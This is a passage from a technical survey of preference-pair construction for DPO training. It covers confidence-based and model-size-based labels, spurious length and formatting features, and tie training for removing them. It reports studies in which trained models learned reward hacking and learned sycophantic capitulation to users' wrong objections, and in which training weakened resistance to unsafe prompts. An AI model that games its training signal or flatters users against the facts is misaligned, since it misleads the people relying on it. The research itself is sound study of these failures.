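| Both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The annotator's labels did better than the human labels in seven of the eight comparisons. With 20% of the human labels, the result was 70.3% against 69.7%, a difference too small to judge from single runs. The comparison may also lack a common baseline. Before DPO, each model learned to imitate the chosen responses, and the annotator and the human labellers chose different ones. If Afzali and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, a weaker start would make a high score easier to get.

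The gain could come from removing wrong labels or from concentrating on easy pairs. One experiment partly separates these explanations by comparing plain DPO on human labels, on the annotator's labels for all pairs, and on the annotator's labels for only the 30% of pairs where it was most confident. Averaged over three datasets, OPT-1.3B scored 65.7%, 66.7% and 70.0%, in that order, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.4%, 60.8% and 66.9%. Most of the improvement came from the choice of pairs, since replacing the human labels added a point or less, while dropping the less confident pairs added 3.3 points for OPT-1.3B and 6.1 for Qwen2.5-7B.

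Both explanations predict this, since confident pairs could be better labelled, easier, or both. Training on the same confident 30% with human labels would separate them. If the human labels did as well as the annotator's, correcting human mistakes could not be the reason. Afzali and colleagues don't report such a run, or how the annotator's accuracy changes with its confidence. Overall, the annotator agreed with the human labels only about 65% of the time, and annotators of up to 7 billion parameters did little better. This would make sense if many of the human choices were close calls, in which case the low weights would remove some real noise.

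High confidence didn't guarantee a sensible label. For a prompt about evading taxes, the annotator had a confidence of 0.9999 in one of two irrelevant replies about downloading something. A pair of identical replies, "You're welcome", got a weight of 0.03, which is good because there was nothing to learn from it. Giving every pair a weight of at least 0.5 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 72.7% to 69.4%, which suggests that near-zero weights for unclear pairs are important.

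These percentages seem unstable, though. The human-label baseline for Qwen2.5-7B on the combined harmlessness and helpfulness data is 61.8% in the filtering experiment and 71.1% in another that appears to use the same setup. A difference of two or three points is therefore weak evidence.

The annotator also failed on responses that the policy wrote during training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.1% when the annotator labelled its fresh responses, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model labelled them. Afzali and colleagues put this down to the fresh responses being unlike those the annotator had learned from. Weighting by confidence didn't help, as the model scored 56.3% without it. An annotator's confidence on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it will label the policy's own samples, which make up confidence-built pairs.

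### The reference model's own probabilities

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, come closest to a confidence gap. For each UltraFeedback pair, they compute the reference model's average log-probability per token for both responses and keep the pair if the two averages differ by at least a threshold $\delta$:

$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta$$

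Here $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. The outer bars take the absolute value, so it doesn't matter which response has the higher average. Suppose response A has an average log-probability of −0.6 per token and B has −1.8. The gap is 1.2, which means that A's tokens are typically about 3.3 times as probable as B's. At a threshold of 1 the pair is kept, and GPT-4's ratings still determine the label. If GPT-4 prefers B, DPO trains the model towards the response with the lower average log-probability.

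Pairs above higher thresholds for the probability gap had wider gaps in GPT-4's ratings. The size of the probability gap is therefore some indication of whether two responses differ in quality, even when the model gives the worse one a higher probability. The paper does not establish why. One possibility is that responses of very different quality also tend to differ in style or fluency, which affects their probabilities. A short, repetitive answer can be more probable than a careful one, so the sign of the gap would be less reliable than its size.

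After DPO on the selected pairs, the models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. One Llama model rose from 7.40 on the full data to 7.80 on 31% of it, and another from 7.74 to 7.88 on 57%. Mistral 7B rose from 6.96 to 7.13 on 70% of the pairs, but to only 6.97 and 6.99 with stricter thresholds. The run that scored 6.99 used 21% of the data, so most of the dataset contributed very little. No run used a random subset of the same size, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the selection and how much from training on fewer pairs.

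This result only partly supports taking labels from the model's confidence. A wide probability gap may indicate that one response is better, but Diwan and colleagues use GPT-4 to determine which. Labeling by confidence would always favor A in the example above, and would reverse every pair where GPT-4's choice differs from the model's.

### Wrong labels against informative pairs

A simple model shows how label noise trades off against the number of pairs. Suppose the measured gap is the true difference in quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If the measured gap is $u$ standard deviations wide, the label is wrong with probability $\Phi(-u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 50% at a gap of 0, 16% at 1 and 2% at 2. If the builder keeps only the pairs with a gap of at least $a$, the share of wrong labels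 among them is

$$\frac{2\int_a^\infty \varphi(u)\,\Phi(-u)\,du}{2\,\Phi(-a)} = \frac{\Phi(-a)}{2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The denominator is the share of pairs kept, so the noise is always a quarter of that share. For 10,000 candidate pairs:

| Pairs kept, widest gaps first | Wrong labels | Right labels minus wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 12.5% | 3,750 |
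| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 950 |

Dropping the half of the pairs with the narrower gaps removes three quarters of the wrong labels but only a quarter of the net signal. Going from 2,000 pairs to 1,000 removes just 75 more wrong labels and nearly half of the remaining signal. Prasad's vote thresholds followed a similar pattern, with the best accuracy at an intermediate threshold.

Wide pairs still contain error. If quality and error have equal spreads, error makes up half of the measured gap on average, whatever the gap's width. For example, if the error is a preference for long answers, a gap of 4 points typically contains 2 points from quality and 2 from length. The widest pairs then have the most reliable labels but also the largest differences in length, so a policy can fit them by learning to write more. Gao's easiest pairs, in which the rejected responses contain giggling,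 may be an extreme case.

Wide pairs have another drawback when the gap measures the policy's own confidence. The policy already favours the chosen response most strongly in those pairs, so it may learn the least from them. A strict threshold also might not reduce noise, because it would keep confident mistakes such as "fatigue".

Weighting pairs by the gap, rather than applying a cut-off, lets the narrower pairs still contribute a little. In all six comparisons that Afzali and colleagues ran, weighting beat keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs, scoring 0.6 to 10.6 points above the better of the two. But weighting still gives the most influence to the widest pairs, and so to any length or style differences that made them wide.

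## Pairs labelled by which model wrote the response

A builder can also replace the judge with a rule that ignores confidence. A large model and a small one answer the same prompts, and the large model's response is always labelled as chosen. As with confidence labels, nobody has to read the responses. Researchers have tested this rule much more thoroughly than confidence labels, and at least one developer has used it to train released models. The results show what a model can learn from a fixed rule, including things the builder did not intend.

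### Learning from two weaker models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by training on pairs of responses that are both worse than its own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two.

The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. After it was trained to imitate responses with three headings, its average fell to 4.4. But after DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and when both responses in each pair had three headings, the average stayed near its original level, at 6.1. DPO moved the model in the direction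 of the difference between the paired responses, far past either one. This strongly supports the hypothesis, but it is also a warning, because the model learned a formatting habit so well.

The practical test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model already trained to follow instructions. Its developers had built preference data from many models' responses, some from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o rate them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used responses from only two small models at a time.

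| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original data, rated by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to improve, and the 1.5B version scores 45.8. Training on data from the best small pair raised OLMo-2-7B from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as training on the original preference data (54.8).

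The size rule makes many mistakes on individual pairs. When GPT-4o labelled the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, it agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than the rule's 63.4. If GPT-4o was usually right where the two disagreed, nearly a fifth of the rule's labels were wrong without measurably lowering the average.

One experiment resembles confidence training because the policy wrote the chosen responses itself. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B Llama model raised its average over eight benchmarks slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

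Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models to see how large the quality gap between paired responses should be. Benchmark scores rose as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during those two runs, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing responses that were better than the student's own.

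### How two weak teachers can point the right way

Suppose a student answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. If the teachers err independently, the better one is right and the other wrong on 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, of questions. The reverse happens on 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. On the remaining questions they give the same answer, so the pair provides no training signal. Of the pairs with different answers, 61% favour the right one, even though imitating either teacher would make the student less accurate.

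Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, in which each model is a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of those angles for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Training moves the student along the chosen teacher's direction minus the rejected teacher's, and the student improves at first if

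$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction perpendicular to the true direction, and so represents the student's errors. $e_\Delta$ is the part of the difference between the teachers perpendicular to the true direction. The inner product is large when training would worsen the student's existing errors.

In the example, the three cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful term is about 0.10. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the harmful term shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

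This argument is less reassuring for someone who builds pairs from a model's own confidence. The theorem requires the teachers' errors to be mostly unrelated to the student's. When the student's own confidence determines the labels, the label errors are the student's errors, and they will tend to point in the harmful direction. This is an inference from the theorem's condition, because the theorem does not cover confidence labels.

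### The rule in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained its open Olmo 3 models on pairs labelled by model size, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. Training it to imitate the 32B model's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

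Qwen3 32B scored 83.2, so this wasn't a case of learning from weaker models. The developers suspect that imitation failed because the student had already trained on better data. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found the same contrast between imitation and preference training with teachers that were weaker. When Qwen3-8B imitated responses from Qwen3-4B, its average score fell from 50.7 to 48.5, but preference training on pairs of 4B and 1.7B responses improved it.

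DPO also raised the Olmo model's chance of solving a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. Sharpening does not easily explain this gain, because it usually makes repeated attempts less varied. The pairs contained information from outside the policy, unlike pairs ranked by the policy's own confidence.

The Olmo developers also found that larger models write longer responses and that the trained model learned to do the same. They kept the extra length for reasoning tasks, where it helped. For chat, they used only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They added pairs judged by GPT-4.1 to the non-reasoning version's data, and the two kinds of pair worked better together than either did alone.

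### Coherence more than correctness

*Decomposing the Delta* describes what such pairs teach Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model. The researchers marked responses from one small reasoning model, s1-7B, as preferred and those from a smaller one, s1-3B, as rejected, without checking any answers. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics about as much as DPO on responses from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, sorted by an answer key.

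They then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced the chosen model with stronger ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science and coding, which the training prompts didn't cover, rose steadily. A judge model rated the reasoning in both responses on five qualities. As the chosen model improved, the gap in step coherence (whether each step follows from the last) grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in one of these qualities worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by.

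Whether the answers were right mattered less. The four combinations of right and wrong answers described earlier raised mathematics accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, with the smallest gain from pairs of two wrong answers. (The 57.26% and 56.63% quoted earlier are scores on science questions, so the two rankings don't conflict.)

The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That may be right, but the stronger models' responses probably also differed from s1-3B's in length, layout and phrasing. The experiments don't control for these differences, and a judge's coherence rating could reflect some of them.

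### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a fixed pair of models makes such differences unusually easy to exploit. Suppose someone has to guess which response is the chosen one, and can see only whether each response has a certain feature, such as a boxed final answer. If just one response has the feature, they pick that one. Otherwise they guess at random.

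Suppose the large model boxes its answer 90% of the time and the small model 30% of the time, independently of each other.

| Who boxes the answer | Probability | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large model | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 1 |
| Only the small model | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.5 |

The guess is right with probability 0.63 + 0.135 + 0.035, which is 0.80. In general, if the chosen responses have the feature at rate $p_c$ and the rejected ones at rate $p_r$,

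$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Curci and colleagues derive this under the assumption that the two responses are independent, but it holds without that assumption. Let $a$ be the probability that only the chosen response has the feature and $b$ the probability that only the rejected one does. The guess is right with probability $a + \frac{1}{2}(1-a-b)$, or $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(a-b)$. Pairs in which both have the feature add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $a - b$ always equals $p_c - p_r$. (If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the guesser picks the one without it, hence the absolute value.)

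Boxing predicts 80% of the labels however many pairs are collected, because the 60-point difference comes from the two models. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the two subjects are equally common, a large model that boxes 90% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its coding answers has the same overall rate, 60%, as a small model that does the reverse. The formula then gives 0.50 for the whole dataset but 0.80 within each subject, and a language model can easily distinguish mathematics from code.

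Drawing the responses from many models can reduce the gap, because the signed differences partly cancel. If three model pairs contribute equally and their differences are +0.6, −0.4 and +0.1, the average is 0.1 and the accuracy falls to 0.55. Pooling doesn't remove a tendency that stronger models share, such as writing longer answers.

### Single pairs against judged data

To test this, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge. They regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. The table shows the results for OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original dataset was made for, and how often the chosen response was longer.

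| Responses | Chosen response longer | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 |

The five single pairs averaged −0.14. The judged data also did better in 18 of 20 comparisons on four other student models, and the two exceptions, both on Mistral 7B, were narrow.

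Length can't be the main reason. Training on the OLMo 2 pairs gave worse results than training on the Qwen3 pairs, even though chosen responses are much longer than rejected ones in the Qwen3 pairs and barely longer in the OLMo 2 pairs. The training loss was also normalized for length. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting in responses to GSM8K problems. They counted eleven features, including boxed answers, bold text and bullet points, and trained a simple classifier on them to separate chosen from rejected responses. It reached an AUROC of 83% on an OLMo 2 pair with little length difference, and 100% on another pair picked to show how extreme the effect can be.

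The policy also fitted single-pair labels more easily than judged ones. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, was about 27% higher than with the judged data, but benchmark scores were lower. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy satisfies the training objective without getting better at the task. The lack of improvement on the benchmarks is stronger evidence for this than the high reward accuracy, since a fixed rule is less noisy than a judge's labels and so easier to fit.

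Some of the losses may have another explanation. Geng and colleagues suspected that pairs do harm when even the rejected model is much better than the student. This was true of all three pairs that lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average. On GSM8K, the student scored 51.86%, while the rejected models scored 67.48% (OLMo 2 1B, fully trained) and at least 79% (Gemma 2 9B). But this can't fully explain the losses, because the Gemma pair gave Mistral its best result even though Mistral is also far weaker than Gemma 2 9B.

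The results also don't refute the gains that Geng and colleagues found. Geng and colleagues trained larger students and used different prompts and generators. In their best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 776. They think the small model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that reached the limit, which removed those failures from their comparison. Curci and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate in their single-pair runs to avoid severe damage.

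### More generators without a judge

Curci and colleagues didn't directly test whether formatting caused the poor results. They considered it impractical to control every relevant feature in such a varied dataset. But a builder could test this on GSM8K alone by rewriting both responses in the same format, keeping the labels, and seeing whether training improved.

Instead, they used more generators, sorting nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. For Qwen2-1.5B, the gain in average score rose from 0.55 points with the average single pair of models to 1.45 with the tiers. It also rose from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B, but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral. The first three results were still well below those with judged data.

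The design removes only part of the problem. Responses from middle-tier models are chosen over the bottom tier's as often as they are rejected in favour of the top tier's, so those models' habits cancel out. The top tier's responses are always chosen and the bottom tier's always rejected, so about two thirds of the difference between those two tiers remains. Changing the generators also changed the quality of the responses. A cleaner comparison in the appendix pools only the models from the earlier experiments. Its improvements over the average single pair were smaller, from −0.04 to 0.39 points.

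### A habit that doesn't show in the pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether size labels pass on unwanted behaviour. The researchers asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage. Training on the size-labelled pairs alone gave 35%, and reversing the labels on the same responses gave 0.6%. Only the labels differed between these last two runs, so their direction must have caused the difference.

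Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference losses produced at least as much of the behaviour as DPO. Training students to imitate the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

Reading the data would not have revealed this behaviour. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 contained a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Chosen responses agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the behaviour, and larger training sets made it stronger. The feature formula covers only part of the risk because it applies only to features that someone can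 identify and count.

Safety tests by Geng and colleagues suggest a similar transfer. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5B version, and training on the 3B model's responses lowered Tülu's resistance to such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original data rated by GPT-4o also lowered it, to 79.1, so the choice of models explains only part of the fall.

### The formula applied to confidence

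The formula doesn't require independent responses, so it also applies when a builder compares two responses and chooses the one the model is more confident in. The two rates are then the shares of higher-confidence and lower-confidence responses that have the feature. If 60% of the higher-confidence responses are short and 40% of the lower-confidence ones are, shortness predicts the label with accuracy 0.60, whether or not short answers are better. This application to confidence is an inference, because Curci and colleagues studied only pairs from different models.

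When one model writes both responses, a feature's predictive accuracy is limited. Suppose the model boxes its answer with probability $p$. Exactly one of two random samples has a box with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Even if the boxed response always has the higher confidence, the accuracy can't exceed $\frac{1}{2} + p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.75. If the model boxes 20% of its answers, the limit is 0.66. Pairs from two different models have no such limit, as the AUROC of 100% shows.

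But confidence methods often pick the most and least confident of many samples. If a model boxes half its answers, eight samples will include both boxed and unboxed answers more than 99% of the time. If boxed answers always received higher confidence, the most confident response would almost always have a box and the least confident would not. Sampling from one model therefore protects less against such differences when the builder selects extremes. The branches in van Niekerk and colleagues' method also start with different words by design, so they may differ in style more than ordinary samples do.

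Comparing confidence across models would bring back the full problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify an author's age group and state their confidence. Average confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 out of 100 across the models, but only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak (0.12). A builder who pooled such models and chose the more confident answer would often just be choosing the model that habitually reports higher confidence.

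### Measured links with length and wording

Total log-probability and the lowest-stretch score from *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* both fall as responses grow longer, so confidence labels based on them favour short responses. Other confidence measures are less strongly linked to length.

In *The First Token Knows* (2026), the correlation between confidence at the first token and the length of a short factual answer ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. If both quantities are roughly normal and have correlation $\rho$, the surer of two random responses is the shorter one with probability

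$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin|\rho|}{\pi}$$

for a negative $\rho$. That gives 0.54 to 0.58, much less than the 82% for Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Selecting wide gaps would strengthen the link. At a correlation of −0.25, when the two responses' confidences differ by two standard deviations, the surer response is the shorter one about 64% of the time.

Some of this link is legitimate, because wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident. After the researchers controlled for correctness, the correlation on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, shrank to −0.02 for Llama and −0.03 for Mistral. On another set, TriviaQA, it was still about −0.18, which corresponds to 0.56. These correlations are across questions, but a preference pair compares answers to one question, where the link could be weaker or stronger.

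Confidence that a model states in words may depend on length even less. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that its rank correlation with response length on hard tasks was −0.02, averaged over models. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found no consistent association between reasoning length and confidence, but the presence or absence of phrases that express certainty or doubt did shift confidence. If such phrases raise the score, choosing the response with the higher score could teach a model to sound certain.

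There are fewer measurements for formatting. Wang and Zhou found that the branch with the highest disparity usually contained written reasoning, which links confidence to the form of a response, though in that case the form was useful. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of French users' choices between chatbot answers, longer answers tended to contain more formatting. Formatting alone identified the winner in 63.5% of comparisons, and adding length raised this only to 63.7%. A confidence score that favours short answers may therefore also favour answers with less formatting.

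A builder can check for these links before training by counting how often each feature appears in the chosen and rejected responses, separately for each subject. A difference doesn't prove that the feature is spurious, because responses that break off before reaching an answer have no boxed answer and should be rejected. On problems with known answers, the builder can repeat the count using only pairs where both responses are correct and complete. A difference that remains is more likely to be a matter of style, and pairs of equal quality are one way to train it out.

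## Pairs of equal quality used to remove spurious features

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that when a spurious feature such as length predicts the labels, adding more pairs from the same source won't fix the problem. They propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses with random labels.

### Two routes to a spurious weight

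Their analysis uses log-linear policies, in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta_c\, \phi_c(x,y) + \theta_s\, \phi_s(x,y)\big)$$

The core features $\phi_c$ make a response better and the spurious features $\phi_s$ don't. $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ are the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ are how far training has moved the two weights from the reference model's. The reward margin is then $\beta(w_c \Delta_c + w_s \Delta_s)$, and DPO amounts to finding the weights that best predict the labels from the feature differences.

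A spurious feature can gain weight because its average differs between chosen and rejected responses (mean bias), or because it correlates with a difference in a core feature (leakage). Each made-up dataset below has equal numbers of two kinds of pairs. A feature's lead is its value in the better response minus its value in the worse one. The weights include the factor $\beta$.

| Dataset | Quality lead, length lead | Better response chosen | Quality weight | Length weight |
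|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 1, +1 and 1, −1 | 90% and 60% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Leakage | 3, +1 and 1, −1 | 75% and 75% | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Both, cancelling | 3, +1 and 1, −1 | 84% and 63% | 0.55 | 0 |

The weights come from matching each margin to the log-odds of the label. In the mean-bias dataset, quality plus length must equal $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, and quality minus length must equal $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. In the leakage dataset, chosen responses are not longer than rejected ones on average. But both kinds of pair must have a margin of 1.10 even though their quality differences are unequal, so DPO penalizes length to make the margins match.

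More data only measures these weights more precisely. With 100 pairs of each kind, the length weight in the mean-bias dataset would be 0.90, give or take 0.20. With 10,000 of each kind, it would be 0.90, give or take 0.02. For one core and one spurious feature, Moya and colleagues' general solution reduces to

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{Q_{cc}\,\mu_s - Q_{cs}\,\mu_c}{Q_{cc}Q_{ss} - Q_{cs}^2}$$

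where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences, and $Q_{cc}$, $Q_{ss}$ and $Q_{cs}$ are the averages of $\Delta_c^2$, $\Delta_s^2$ and $\Delta_c\Delta_s$. Mean bias enters through $\mu_s$ and leakage through $Q_{cs}$, and the number of pairs appears nowhere. The formula replaces the DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ with $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4}$, so it is accurate only while margins stay small.

The last dataset in the table is an exception. Its labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula on quality alone. Chosen responses are longer in 60% of pairs and length correlates with quality, but these two effects cancel, so the best length weight is zero. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, under which the weight is only "generically" nonzero. The cancellation requires the policy to judge quality perfectly and the labels to depend on nothing else, which is unlikely in real data. If the policy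 can judge quality only roughly, length adds information and gains weight.

A weight on a spurious feature does harm when the feature stops correlating with quality. For example, if a response is better than its rival by 1 but shorter by 2, the policy from the mean-bias dataset would rank it lower, because it gains 1.30 for quality and loses 1.80 for length. In a simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlation at test time. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

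### Why a tie acts only on the spurious weight

A tie consists of two responses that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, with each marked as the winner half the time. The core difference is zero, so the margin is $m = \beta w_s d$, where $d$ is the difference in the spurious feature. The average loss over the two labels is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

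Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\frac{1}{2}[\sigma(m) - \sigma(-m)]$, which equals $\frac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$. The margin doesn't contain $w_c$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}}}{\partial w_c} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}}}{\partial w_s} = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

Suppose a policy with a length weight of 0.90 is trained on a tie whose responses differ in length by 1. The pair pushes the length weight up with strength $\sigma(-0.9)$, or 0.29, if the longer response is labelled as preferred, and down with strength 0.71 if the shorter one is. Both labels are equally likely, so the weight falls on average. Once the policy has no preference between the two responses, $m$ is zero and the pushes cancel. In the earlier formula for noisy labels, a tie has a flip rate of one half, so the best margin is $\log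 1 = 0$.

Ties can't drive the spurious weight all the way to zero while ordinary pairs keep pushing it up. If ties make up a share $t$ of the training set, and the feature's average squared difference is $v$ times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the weight shrinks to at most

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t) + t\,v}$$

of its former size. With 30% ties, that is 0.70 when $v = 1$ and 0.32 when $v = 5$, so ties with a large spurious difference are worth much more. The bound assumes that adding ties doesn't indirectly strengthen the pull towards the spurious feature. The core weight can still change, because DPO readjusts it as the spurious weight falls. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, it moved towards the value it would have had without any spurious features.

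The ties needn't be exact. Small random quality differences did little harm in the simulations as long as the spurious differences were much larger.

### Choosing which ties to add

A policy learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to choose useful ties. Both first train a policy on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to score candidate ties. They then add the highest-scoring ties to the ordinary pairs and train again from the original starting model.

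The more exact score is influence, which estimates how much one tie would reduce the policy's overall reliance on spurious features. Let $E$ be the average of $(w_s \Delta_s)^2$ over ordinary pairs. For tie $j$, with margin $m_j$ and spurious difference $d_j$, the predicted reduction in $E$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K^{-1} d_j \big\rangle$$

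Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $\nabla_s E$ is the gradient of $E$ with respect to the spurious weights, and $K$ measures how strongly the DPO loss resists a change in those weights once the core weights have readjusted. The tanh factor gives the strength of the tie's effect on the weights, and the inner product gives its direction, which matters when there are several spurious features. A tie can weaken a preference for long answers while strengthening one for bullet points, so its influence can be negative.

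To first order, the best ties to choose are those with the largest influence. This result assumes a log-linear policy that has fully converged, ties with identical core features, and few enough ties that they don't interfere with each other. It also requires knowing the spurious features. For language models, the researchers replace $E$ with the average squared margin on a separate set of ties and approximate the curvature.

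The score that takes less compute is the absolute reward margin, $|m_j|$, which requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses. To justify it, the researchers assume that the spurious differences in the ties are independent, follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and vary in the same proportions as in ordinary pairs. Under these assumptions, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to $m_j \tanh(m_j/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. With a single spurious feature, both scores give the same ranking.

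Selecting by margin is risky outside a controlled experiment, where some pairs in the pool may not be equal in quality. The policy's margin on those pairs may be wide because it reflects the difference in quality, and the rule would then pick them first.

### Hotels and blue diamonds

Both papers tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with synthetic hotel recommendations. In the earlier experiment, quality depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Street number, building age, lobby size and several other details correlated with quality in training but didn't affect it. The table shows the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly. The "low contrast" ties differed less usefully in the spurious details.

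| Training | Correlation as in training | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra data can't explain the difference between them on the reversed test. Neither a leftover shortcut nor a reversed one would explain why the model trained with high-contrast ties did worst when the correlation was absent. The number of ties is unclear because the paper gives 0.3 as the share of ordinary pairs, while the researchers' own post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), describes adding 30% ties.

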